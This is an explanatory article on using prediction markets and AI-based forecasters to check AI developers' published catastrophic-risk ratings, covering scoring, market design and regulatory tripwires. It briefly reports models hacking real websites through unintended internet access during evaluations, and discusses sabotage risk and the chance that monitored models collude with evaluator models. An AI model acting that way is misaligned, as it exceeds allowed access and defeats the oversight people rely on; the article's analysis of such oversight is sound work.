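# Prediction markets on AI precursor events as a check on developers' reported risk

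## What AI developers report about risk, and what a prediction market is

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish judgements, in words or numbers, of how dangerous those models are. These judgements are the developers' *reported risk*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issues a periodic report on catastrophic risk. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, classifies its models by how dangerous their abilities are. Outsiders have little to check these judgements against, because they see only part of the evidence and no AI catastrophe has happened yet.

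A *prediction market* is a market in contracts that pay out depending on whether a stated event happens. The price of a contract is a rough public estimate of the event's probability. A contract on an AI catastrophe would be nearly useless, since the winners might not survive to be paid. One proposal is therefore to let people trade on events that would come earlier, such as a serious incident or a regulator's order, and to compare the prices with AI developers' claims about risk.

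### The ratings

Anthropic manages catastrophic risk under a voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes these every three to six months and shares them with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees. Each report covers the whole company, including models that only its staff use.

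The first of them, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covered four threats. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage, where a model inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, as "very low but not negligible". It gave the same rating to the risk that a model helps someone make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. It rated the risk from automated research, which could speed up dangerous technologies, as "very low". For new kinds of weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19, it reported "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

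An earlier report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), had concluded the previous October that the risk of sabotage was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic also rates individual models in the system card, a long technical document that accompanies each release. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic based its rating on a comparison with Claude Fable 5. It argued that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts harmfully of its own accord), and that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits.

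In its second Risk Report, on 14 August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating one step to reflect uncertainty. Anthropic's public safety roadmap, updated in October 2026, still includes a passage dated February that calls the risk of catastrophic sabotage very low.

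OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead has two capability levels that call for safeguards: High, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical, for models that could open new ones. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. That was a claim about what the model might be able to do, and a capability level doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is as a result.

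None of these ratings comes with a probability. Anthropic's web page of changes to the policy describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but a rating of "very low" doesn't quantify it. The February account of sabotage does include one number, a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, which Anthropic gives as an example of a very large effect. However, it gives no baseline for that increase, which could mean a rise from 1 in a million to 1.5 in a million or from 10% to 15%.

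The August report came closer to arithmetic. As thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lays out the argument, Anthropic split the risk into three kinds of misalignment: the kind it knows about, an unknown kind that shows up across a broad range of situations, and an unknown kind that shows up only in particular contexts. It then broke each into three factors:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_i P(\text{misalignment}_i)\times \text{harm if it occurs}_i \times \text{share left unmitigated}_i$$

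thezvi calls this an accounting identity, true by definition and hard to use, and the trouble is visible as soon as one tries. Anthropic fills the slots with phrases. Unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and its harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" as 1 in 100 and another as 1 in 10,000, and both assume that safeguards would fail to stop 40% of the harm. The first gets 0.4% of the full harm, the second 0.004%. They differ a hundredfold and would both nod at the same sentence.

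### What nobody can test

A forecast stated as a number can be scored against what happens. The Brier score, a standard measure, penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who said 12% receives a penalty of 0.0144 if the event does not happen and 0.7744 if it does. Over many forecasts, these penalties form a record of the forecaster's accuracy. The phrase "very low" cannot be scored this way, so a developer could use it for a decade without anyone being able to show that it was miscalibrated.

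The label is also too coarse to show changes that the developer itself sees. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's full rating for Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", a much stronger model from earlier in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rates the risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. That wording would fit either a doubling of the risk or a twentyfold increase.

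People also can't bet directly on the two quantities Anthropic assesses in each Risk Report. Marginal risk is the danger Anthropic's systems add to what other developers' systems already pose. Absolute risk is the danger there would be if every developer had models and practices like the company's. Both are sensible things for a company to consider, but settling a bet on marginal risk would require someone to say what would have happened without Anthropic, and no event could settle a bet on absolute risk because it describes a hypothetical world.

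Developers do revise their risk ratings, but so far they have done so because of their own discoveries. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons help did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models to produce training feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms. When the company found the gap, it searched the transcripts, saw no clearly concerning misuse, and judged it very unlikely that real-world risk had increased. It still raised its February risk rating from very low to low, because the February analysis had left those platforms out. No event in the world has shown that the first rating was wrong or that the second is right.

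Outside review helps, up to a point. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the automated-research section of the February report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff, with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release: its own evaluations, and the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. Prediction markets deal with this second kind of evidence, which concerns whether an observable event has happened.

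The Trust can now request such a review, but reviews are not automatic, and The Next Web noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomed the new reports for their transparency but observed that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access.

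### Why the ratings might be off

A developer has several reasons to prefer a low risk rating. Customers prefer safe products, regulators leave safe products alone, and a high rating can oblige the company to add expensive safeguards while its competitors carry on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges this competitive pressure, saying that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. For this reason, Anthropic no longer commits to keeping its own absolute risk at an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals do. In the February report, Anthropic also used low ratings from its own employees as the premise for a conclusion that benefits the company, namely that its continued development passes a societal cost-benefit test.

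Wishful thinking can influence a developer's risk report even if nobody lies. Someone has to choose which threats to model, which surveys to run and when the evidence is good enough. As tests become less informative, those choices depend more on judgement, which leaves more room for wishful thinking. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that ruling out that its models had reached its threshold for automated research took more subjective assessments than it would like. By August, its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models, and Axios quoted the company as saying it was less confident in that part of its assessment than before.

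Developers can also be under pressure to overstate risk. Calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful, which is good publicity. Danger is also a respectable reason to keep a model from the public and from competitors. Anthropic told Axios that its unreleased Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to ship. thezvi suggested several good reasons for keeping it in-house, including specialisation for internal work, actual danger, and worry about accelerating other developers. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applies. They also could not tell an honest announcement of danger from one exaggerated to restrict access.

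Caution can also raise a reported rating. By Anthropic's own account, the August rise to "low" put the rating higher than its argument supported. Anthropic had a Claude model review the draft against internal records, and The Next Web reports that the review described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Erring upwards is a reasonable way to run a safety programme, but it makes the published rating a poor guide to what the company's experts believe, because readers don't know how much was added for caution.

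### How a contract works

An *event contract*, as American law calls it, pays $1 if a stated event happens before a stated date, and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 12 cents, a buyer gains 88 cents if the event happens in time and loses 12 cents if it doesn't. The seller keeps the buyer's 12 cents if the event doesn't happen in time and loses 88 cents if it does. The exchange has the seller put up the 88 cents at the start, so the full dollar is there whoever wins.

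Now suppose the buyer thinks the event has probability *q*. Leaving fees aside, her average profit per contract is

$$q \times 0.88 - (1-q)\times 0.12 = q - 0.12.$$

If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens trades at 12 cents, a buyer who believes the event has a 20% chance expects to make 8 cents. A seller who believes it has a 5% chance expects to make 7 cents. Someone who believes the chance is exactly 12% has no reason to buy or sell, so people read the price as a probability of about 12%, though this is only approximately right. Traders can also sell before the outcome is known. If alarming news pushes the price to 30 cents, the buyer can sell for a profit of 18 cents.

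Prediction markets depend on *resolution*, the decision under a contract's written rules on whether the event happened and who gets paid. This can be difficult even when the event is a published rating. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low" while section 2.4 gave it as "very low". Before the correction, a judge resolving a contract on whether Anthropic would rate those models' alignment risk above "very low" would have paid the buyers based on the summary, but the sellers based on section 2.4. Good rules specify the document, passage and date to use, and how to handle later edits.

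Platforms also differ in how they reward accuracy. Kalshi, an exchange under US federal supervision, and Polymarket, which developed around cryptocurrency, both take real money, so traders can profit from better information and lose money through carelessness. Manifold runs the same kind of market with play currency, and the reward is mostly reputation. On Metaculus, which is not strictly a market, users enter probabilities directly. The site combines these into a community forecast and scores each user once the answer is known. All four platforms produce a number that anyone can compare with a developer's statement.

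### Events that come before a catastrophe

A *precursor event* is an observable event, short of catastrophe, that would raise the risk of catastrophe or show that the risk has risen. Three kinds come up repeatedly.

The most intuitive precursor events are incidents, such as an AI model breaking into a real organisation's systems during a test. thezvi notes that in one set of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. A contract that settled on public disclosure, with a deadline before that review, would have paid the people who bet that nothing had happened.

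A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a developer or regulator promises stricter safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets one for automated research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its previous best rate and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. This definition is precise by the standards of the field, but Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold has been met and can rewrite the definition.

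A *regulatory trigger* is an official act or legal condition, so someone other than the developer decides whether it has occurred. For example, a contract could pay if California obtains a civil penalty against a named company before a given date under SB 53, the state's transparency law for frontier AI developers. It is much easier to settle a contract on a court record than on a capability assessment, but the penalty may come long after the danger or concern only a late filing.

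Prices on events like these could make a developer's risk statement more honest, meaning closer to what the company's own experts believe, because the company would be expected to explain a visible gap between its rating and the price. They could also make the statement more accurate, meaning closer to the truth, because traders know or consider things that the company does not. An honest statement may still be inaccurate, since a sincere developer can be badly wrong.

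## How a market price could test a developer's risk estimate

Suppose a developer publishes a 5% chance that its models will cause a certain kind of serious incident within a year, while a contract on that incident trades at 20 cents on the dollar. At least one of these estimates is badly off. Without the market, outsiders could only wait and count incidents, and a single incident would be weak evidence against the developer's estimate, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen.

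The wait would be long. Imagine that the developer gives 5% for each of many independent events, and that the true chance each time is 20%. An event that happens is four times as likely under the higher figure, so it multiplies the odds in that figure's favour by 4. An event that fails to happen multiplies them by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. On a logarithmic scale, the average gain per event is

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.20}{0.05}+0.8\ln\frac{0.80}{0.95}\approx 0.140.$$

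Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total log-likelihood ratio of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 21 events. At one event a year, that would take about two decades. AI incidents are also unlikely to be independent, since a single weak safeguard can cause several of them, and dependence would raise the number of events needed.

A price shows the disagreement on the first day, but not who is right. The case for believing the price rests mostly on how markets have done elsewhere. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) collects some of that record. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts 6 times out of 8, and the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade on US presidential elections, were more accurate than major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. Traders can learn from their mistakes on sales and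 elections because the results arrive on schedule, but they get much less practice with serious AI incidents.

### Three ways to give a price consequences

A gap between the market price and a developer's risk estimate has no effect unless someone acts on it. The mildest response is for a journalist, auditor or regulator to publish the two side by side and ask the developer to explain the difference, which requires no new powers. The developer can reply that too few people trade in the market or that the traders are ignorant, and may be right about both. It can also avoid the comparison by never giving a numerical estimate.

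Publication would matter more if prices reflected information from inside the company. The forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* argues that they would, because markets reveal what insiders know as well as pooling public information. An employee who has watched a safety test fail can buy contracts and push the price up without telling anyone why. As an example of prices affecting politics, the post cites the replacement of Joe Biden as a presidential candidate in 2024. It also lists drawbacks: dangerous information could leak, people might change their behaviour for the worse if they expected leaks, and the labs might grow even richer because they have both the best information and the best AI for trading on it.

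A regulator could go further and promise to act whenever the price crosses a set threshold. Economists have long discussed this approach for banks. *Financial Market Signals and Banking Supervision* credits Evanoff and Wall with the idea of using market signals as trip wires that force regulators to act. This would prevent forbearance, the habit of letting a troubled bank keep operating. An AI regulator facing a rich and popular company would be tempted to wait too.

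The harshest option is to make the developer trade at the probability it reports. A company that claims 5% might have to sell, at 5 cents each, up to 100,000 contracts that pay $1 if the event happens. If the true chance is 20%, it loses an average of 15 cents per contract, or $15,000 if it sells all of them. Banking has a partial precedent for this too. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) describes a proposal to make banks regularly issue subordinated debt, whose holders are repaid only after other creditors. Supervisors could then watch the debt's price for signs of trouble.

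### Abaluck's tripwire

The economist Jason Abaluck has developed a version of the tripwire for AI that is tied to forecasts by AI models, with markets in a supporting role. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) first criticizes rules that wait for a dangerous capability to appear, since a forecast can come earlier. The measured capability may also be a poor guide to danger, or a test may detect it only after a more dangerous ability that nobody measured has arrived.

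Under his proposal, a government agency or an outside body would build a set of "evaluators", forecasting systems based on frontier models. The evaluators would have read-only access to every frontier lab's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate the probability of specific disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the lab's current and planned work goes ahead. A dashboard would track the estimates, and a rule fixed beforehand would combine them into a headline figure, perhaps by taking the highest.

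When the headline figure crossed the threshold, the lab would have to pause frontier development while human auditors examined it. The pause would end once the forecast risk *given resumption* had fallen for a fixed period. This is an advantage, because many proposals for a pause include no condition for ending it. Abaluck doesn't specify what the threshold should be. He writes that a risk of extinction above 10% within the next year would demand immediate action, but leaves lower thresholds to separate analysis.

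He wants each forecast to be as specific as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi, with five components fixed in advance:

| Component | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Conditioning event | OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general API access before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Time limit | 1 June 2029 |
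| Place and population | Anywhere in the world; human deaths |
| Causal role of the model | Access to GPT-7 was a necessary or substantial contributing factor |

The last row would be the hardest to settle. In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) say that a workable contract needs an outcome anyone can check, a data source that will last, an event too large for one trader to influence, and enough public interest to attract trading. A contract on whether AI *caused* something fails their first requirement, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. They also reject any source that depends on one company's voluntary disclosure, which would exclude most contracts on a developer's own risk reports.

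Nobody could test the evaluators on million-death disasters, so Abaluck would test them on things that happen more often, such as model release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and security incidents short of disaster. He would check whether evaluators with inside access beat both prediction markets and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Abaluck finds that on ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, the best language models now roughly match the median member of the public but still do worse than superforecasters. He would supplement the evaluators' forecasts with less frequent ones from superforecasters until the models catch up.

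The evaluators would take public market prices as one of their inputs, and labs could also run internal markets in which employees receive seed money they have to trade with. Abaluck prefers models for the main task because a market needs liquidity on every contract, while a model can answer thousands of questions and update them daily.

Using evaluators creates problems that a market doesn't have. The models under examination might collude with the evaluators, so Abaluck would draw evaluators from several sources and not tell the labs which ones were in use. Labs might also conceal evidence, and he proposes penalties for this up to criminal liability. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in sealed environments that release only probabilities, and only the regulator would get the records explaining them. Outsiders would therefore see a number without the reasons for it and would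 have to trust whoever ran the system. They don't have to trust a market's operator in the same way, because anyone who thinks the price is wrong can bet against it.

### Making the developer quote a price

Hanson's *logarithmic market scoring rule* offers a practical way to hold a developer to its number. It is a formula that acts as a market maker, always ready to sell either side of a contract. The sponsor chooses an opening price and a number *b*, in dollars, which sets how much trading it takes to move the price. If traders have bought $q_Y$ contracts on YES and $q_N$ on NO, the formula's running total is

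$$C = b\ln\left(e^{q_Y/b}+e^{q_N/b}\right),$$

and the price of YES is

$$p=\frac{e^{q_Y/b}}{e^{q_Y/b}+e^{q_N/b}}.$$

A trader pays the difference between *C* after her purchase and *C* before it. Each contract she buys makes the next one slightly dearer.

Say a developer claims 5%, opens the market there, and sets *b* at $10,000. A trader who believes 20% buys YES until the price reaches 20 cents, because beyond that point the contracts cost more than she thinks they are worth. She gets 15,581 contracts for $1,719, or about 11 cents each. If the event happens she gains $13,863, and if it doesn't she loses the $1,719. By her estimate, her expected profit is $1,398. The developer is on the other side of these trades, so if she is right, its expected loss is the same amount.

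The sponsor knows its worst loss in advance. *LOPMM* (2026) derives the loss as *b* times the natural logarithm of the closing price over the opening price of whichever outcome occurs. The loss is largest when traders push that price to $1. If *b* is $10,000 and the market opens at 50%, the maximum loss is *b* ln 2, or $6,931, whether or not the event happens. If the market opens at 10%, the maximum is *b* ln 10, or $23,026, if the event happens, but only $1,054 if it doesn't. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the maximum as *b* ln *n* for a market that has *n* possible outcomes and opens with no contracts sold. A regulator could make the developer deposit the maximum loss at the start, so that traders would still get paid if the event bankrupted the company.

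Hanson proves that a market's sponsor, whom he calls the patron, minimises her expected payments by opening the market at her true belief. A developer that privately believes the probability is 20% but opens the market at 5% expects to pay $1,398 more than if it had opened at 20%. This is 0.140 times *b*, the same 0.140 that measured the evidence from each event above. The developer therefore has a financial incentive to open at its honest estimate, and traders can then make the price more accurate.

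But $1,398 is trivial for a company whose sales may depend on a low rating. For the same understatement to cost $100 million in expectation, *b* would have to be about $715 million, and the developer would have to deposit about $2.1 billion to cover the worst-case loss. A large developer might be able to afford that for one contract, but probably not for fifty. At affordable sizes, the subsidy mostly buys information from traders. Fradkin and colleagues want labs, technology companies and donors to sponsor AI markets for that information, setting aside whether the sponsors are honest.

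The formula does at least let a market work with very few traders. In an ordinary betting market, a trader needs someone willing to take the other side. An earlier paper by Hanson, *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, explains that his rules act as a market maker when many people trade and as a simple scoring rule when few do. One knowledgeable person can move the price to her own estimate and expect a profit. An obscure contract, such as one on a security incident at a particular lab, may have only one knowledgeable trader.

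### Whether a price is a probability

Reading 12 cents as a probability of about 12% assumes that the price reflects what traders believe on average. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that it need not. In his model, traders have fixed budgets and care only about expected profit, so each spends everything on whichever side looks underpriced. At a price of 20 cents, a dollar buys five YES contracts or 1.25 NO contracts. Every YES needs a matching NO, so NO buyers must spend four dollars for every dollar spent on YES. The price therefore settles at 20 cents when traders who think the chance exceeds 20% hold 20% of the money.

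The average belief could still vary widely. If the pessimists are certain of disaster and everyone else believes just under 20%, the average is close to 36%. If the pessimists believe just over 20% and everyone else thinks the event impossible, it is close to 4%. For a price $\pi$, the mean belief can lie anywhere between $\pi^2$ and $2\pi-\pi^2$. At 2 cents, the range runs from 0.04% to nearly 4%, a roughly hundredfold difference, which is as wide as the gap between two readers' interpretations of "very unlikely".

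Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that real traders are cautious and rarely stake everything. They gave each trader logarithmic utility, a standard model in which an extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor. A trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* then buys

$$x = y\,\frac{q-\pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

contracts, with a negative number meaning that she sells. Purchases and sales have to cancel out, and if wealth is unrelated to belief, they do so only when the price equals the mean belief. If the wealthy hold different beliefs, their beliefs count for more. That may help, if people become wealthy by being right.

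They then varied how cautious the traders were. When beliefs were spread over ten percentage points, the price usually stayed within a point of the mean belief, with larger errors when traders were indifferent to risk. The price matched the mean best between 20 and 80 cents and worst near 0 or $1. Traders with little fear of risk pushed prices towards 50 cents, which makes unlikely events look more likely than traders believe. Very cautious traders pushed prices away from 50 cents.

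Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objected to an early version of Manski's paper on the grounds that nobody had claimed the price was the mean belief, only that it predicted well, and that Manski hadn't offered anything that predicts better. That answer is good enough for a well-tested market, but it is weaker for AI incidents, where there are few outcomes to test the price against. If a developer claimed a 5% risk, a 20-cent price would show real disagreement under any plausible model of traders. But a 2-cent price against a claim of 1% might not reflect any disagreement, and most events that developers call "very low" risk are in that range.

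### Wrong prices that nobody corrects

Low prices on distant events have a further problem, because correcting them ties up money. Take an event with a true probability of 2% over three years, and a trader who knows this and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. To sell YES at price *p*, she puts up $1-p$ dollars and has a 98% chance of collecting $1 at the end. She comes out ahead only if

$$\frac{0.98}{1-p} > 1.04^3 \approx 1.125,$$

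which means a price above about 13 cents. A buyer with the same knowledge would want the price below 1.8 cents. Anywhere in between, well-informed traders have no reason to trade, and a price of 10 cents on a 2% event can sit there for years.

Because of this error, a company that honestly reported 2% would face a market price five times as high, and critics would accuse it of hiding something. The error is smaller for shorter contracts. With one year to run, the seller's threshold drops to about 6 cents.

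Exchanges can also pay interest on traders' tied-up money. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions, including the collateral behind them, to users who keep a minimum balance. If that rate held for three years, the seller's threshold in the example would fall from 13 cents to about 3.6. But the rate is variable and has already fallen from 4.05% when the scheme launched. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage, advertises 3.13% on the market value of contracts from the exchange ForecastEx, which would put the threshold near 5 cents. The only evidence for Polymarket is a headline, Digital Money Box's *Polymarket Lures Bettors With Highest 4% Yield Amid Kalshi's Weekly Volume Surge*, which is weak support for any calculation. Anyone comparing a long-dated price with a developer's claim should first check what interest the exchange was paying.

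### When the price changes the event

A more serious flaw of tripwires is that they can leave a market with no accurate price. Suppose that an incident has a 30% chance if a lab's work continues and 5% if the regulator pauses it, and that the regulator has promised to pause at any price of 20 cents or more. Traders who expect no pause will pay 30 cents, but that price triggers the pause, which makes the contract worth only 5 cents. If the price falls to 5 cents, the regulator won't pause the work, and the contract is worth 30 cents again. Every other price is wrong too, because the contract is worth 5 cents whenever the price is at least 20 cents and 30 cents whenever it is lower.

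Bond and colleagues analysed this problem for company shares, using the example of a board that might replace a bad chief executive. A middling share price could mean that the executive is adequate, or that he is terrible and investors expect the board to remove him. Similarly, a low price on an AI incident could mean that a model is safe or that traders expect the regulator to halt it.

In the model, the board also has its own reading of the company's true condition, with an error of at most $\kappa$ in either direction. Replacing the executive would improve that condition by *T*, and two conditions that share the same price are at least *T* apart. So if $\kappa$ is less than *T*/2, the board can use its reading to tell which condition the price reflects, and act correctly. If its reading is only slightly better than that limit, there are also equilibria in which it intervenes too often.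 Once the error goes much beyond *T*/2, no equilibrium exists, which the paper interprets as a breakdown in trade, with market makers withdrawing rather than losing money. A regulator therefore can't substitute market prices for inspecting the labs, because it needs the inspections to interpret the prices.

A smoother rule avoids the contradiction. If the chance of a pause rises steadily from zero at 10 cents to certainty at 30 cents, the incident contract trades at about 18.9 cents, which is consistent with the 44% chance of a pause at that price. But a regulator that would certainly want to pause work with a 30% risk now does so less than half the time. Bond and colleagues prove more generally that a regulator committed to a rule based on a single price can't always get the intervention it wants.

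They also suggest a second market on whether the regulator will act. If the incident contract trades at 5 cents and the pause contract at 95 cents, traders think the model is dangerous and expect a halt. If both are near zero, traders think it is safe. In theory this works no matter how poor the regulator's own information is.

Experimental results have been less favorable. Prescott and Price (2012), in *Experimenting with Contingent Capital Triggers*, describe laboratory markets with 424 students. In each session, ten of them traded an asset worth between $2 and $8. With no trigger, prices settled close to the asset's value. The closest match to a pause that removes the danger was a trigger that automatically converted the asset when its price fell below $5, adding $2 to its value. With that trigger, 38% of conversion decisions were wrong for assets worth $3 to $5. When other students acted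 as regulators and decided whether to convert after seeing the price, they were wrong about half the time in some cases near the threshold.

*An experimental analysis of contingent capital triggering mechanisms* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2011), which reported those results, also tested the second market. Mistakes remained frequent, contrary to the theory. The stakes were small and the traders were students, so professionals might do better. But these students priced the asset well until its value depended on its price, which suggests that the trigger caused the mistakes.

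The theory is still developing. *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger* (Pennacchi and Tchistyi, 2019) identifies an error that invalidates the main theorem of a 2015 paper on share-price triggers, so such triggers have not all been proven unworkable. *Market-Based Mechanisms* (Valenzuela-Stookey and Poggi, 2021) examines more generally which price-based policies can withstand both manipulation and multiple equilibria.

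A regulator that relies on a market price can make it less informative, even without a fixed trigger for acting. *Government intervention and information aggregation* (Bond and Goldstein, 2014) models speculators who dislike risk. In the model, a government that acts on its own information removes some of that risk. If it acts on the price instead, speculators lose this protection and trade less aggressively, so the price reflects less of their information.

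### Contracts that a pause cancels

Another fix is to cancel the bet and refund everyone if the regulator orders a pause. Traders then need only consider what happens if work continues. In the example, they would pay 30 cents no matter how likely a pause was. Hanson's rule suits such contracts well, because a bet on an incident *given* no pause leaves the market's probability of a pause unchanged.

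Unfortunately, a regulator doesn't decide at random when to hold back. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, with a 50% chance of an incident if work continues, and half are sound, with a 10% chance. Before anyone inspects a model, its risk is 30%. Inspectors then catch nine in ten of the dangerous models and wrongly halt one in ten of the sound ones. Among the models that escape a pause, only a tenth are dangerous, and the incident rate is

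$$0.1\times 50\% + 0.9\times 10\% = 14\%.$$

Traders who foresee the inspections will price the contract at 14 cents, which is the correct forecast for models that escape a pause. But a regulator who took it as the risk of letting an uninspected model proceed would underestimate that risk by more than half and wrongly place it below the 20-cent line. The better the inspectors are, the larger this underestimate becomes.

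Abaluck distinguishes between a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of disaster in worlds where the work goes ahead, and what a policymaker wants to know, which is how that probability would change if she intervened. He settles for conditional forecasts because the effect of an intervention depends too much on its details. He accepts that these forecasts can show a need for action without showing which action to take. Inside access should reduce the problem, because an evaluator that sees what the inspectors see has less to infer from their decision.

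Traders also have little incentive to correct a price when the contract will probably be cancelled. If a pause is 95% likely, a trader who spots a mistake can profit from it only one time in twenty, and otherwise gets her money back months later. The standard solution to the selection problem is for the regulator to decide a few cases by lottery, so that some models escape the pause at random. That might be tolerable for minor rules, but it seems unlikely that a regulator would let a possibly catastrophic training run continue on that basis.

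### What bank supervisors and markets each knew

Banking offers a direct comparison between market prices and confidential official judgements. In *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, Berger, Davies and Flannery (1998) tested whether US supervisors' ratings of large bank holding companies or the assessments of bond and stock markets better predicted later changes in the banks' performance. The supervisors were much less accurate overall than either market, though they may have been more accurate when their inspections were recent. Supervisors and bond-rating agencies each had some information that would have helped the other. Berger and colleagues softened the overall result to "generally less accurate" in the version published in 2000.

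For AI, this suggests that prices would be most useful in the months between inspections, when an evaluator's knowledge of a lab is out of date. But the comparison with banks makes AI markets look more reliable than they would be, because investors trade bank shares and bonds in large amounts whether or not a supervisor is watching, and they lose their own money if the bank fails. Most people whom an AI catastrophe would harm will never have held a contract on it.

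## Markets on AI events so far: what they ask, how they settle, how much is traded

Prediction markets now handle far more money than they did when economists ran most of the studies that support them. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) reports that the investment firm a16z put October 2026 trading at $123.6 billion. The article is machine-written, but its figures imply about $78 billion for September, which is consistent with the $19.46 billion that ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) reported for one week that month. The October total counts each contract at its $1 face value, so buying 1,000 contracts at 2 cents each adds $1,000 to the total but costs $20.

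Most trading on Kalshi and Polymarket is on sport. Their combined volume doubled between May and July, largely because of sport, according to Radde's (2026) *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, for the Pew Research Center. In the 30 days to 20 November, sports contracts and combination bets made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume, and finance and economics together less than 1%, according to UA.News' *Institutional trading volumes on prediction market platform Kalshi rose 4,124%*. Polymarket is more varied, with sport at 37% of its volume in early 2026, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column by the blogger Scott Alexander. Election trading rises and falls with the election cycle. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counted $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections and $2.7 billion on those of 2026.

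AI markets account for very little of the trading. An analysis in Asterisk (2026) covered both exchanges from January 2024 to March 2026 and found a few dozen markets tracking AI, with $25 million traded on which company would have the top model. It also found that sport, crypto prices and elections made up over 80% of Polymarket's volume. The October total is nearly 5,000 times the AI figure, and differences in counting are far too small to explain that gap.

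### What the AI contracts are about

In January 2026, Solflare, a crypto wallet app that appears to carry Kalshi's contracts, showed eight markets at the top of its AI list, none of them about harm. Six were about how models would rank, and these had 87% of the $4.1 million in trading. The other two were about a *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and when OpenAI would achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

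The ranking markets mostly settle on Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two AI answers. Arena has a "style control" setting that adjusts its rankings for the length and formatting of answers. For the end of November 2025, Polymarket ran one market on the best model and a separate one with style control on. Accrue lists the first at $7.5 million and the second at $924,000. Ranking markets on more distant dates are much smaller, as a copy of Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* shows.

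Traders also bet on the companies' finances. By 28 October 2026 they had put $6 million into Polymarket's contract on the timing of Anthropic's stock market listing, according to CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*. More than a dozen related markets covered details such as which exchange Anthropic would list on. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* is one of the smaller ones.

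A few contracts are more closely related to danger. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* tracks a Polymarket contract on an announcement, which OpenAI could make or withhold for many reasons. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* gives the rules of a Kalshi contract on new federal law. Struct tracked a contract on ChatGPT outages, which, unlike the other two, is about something going wrong.

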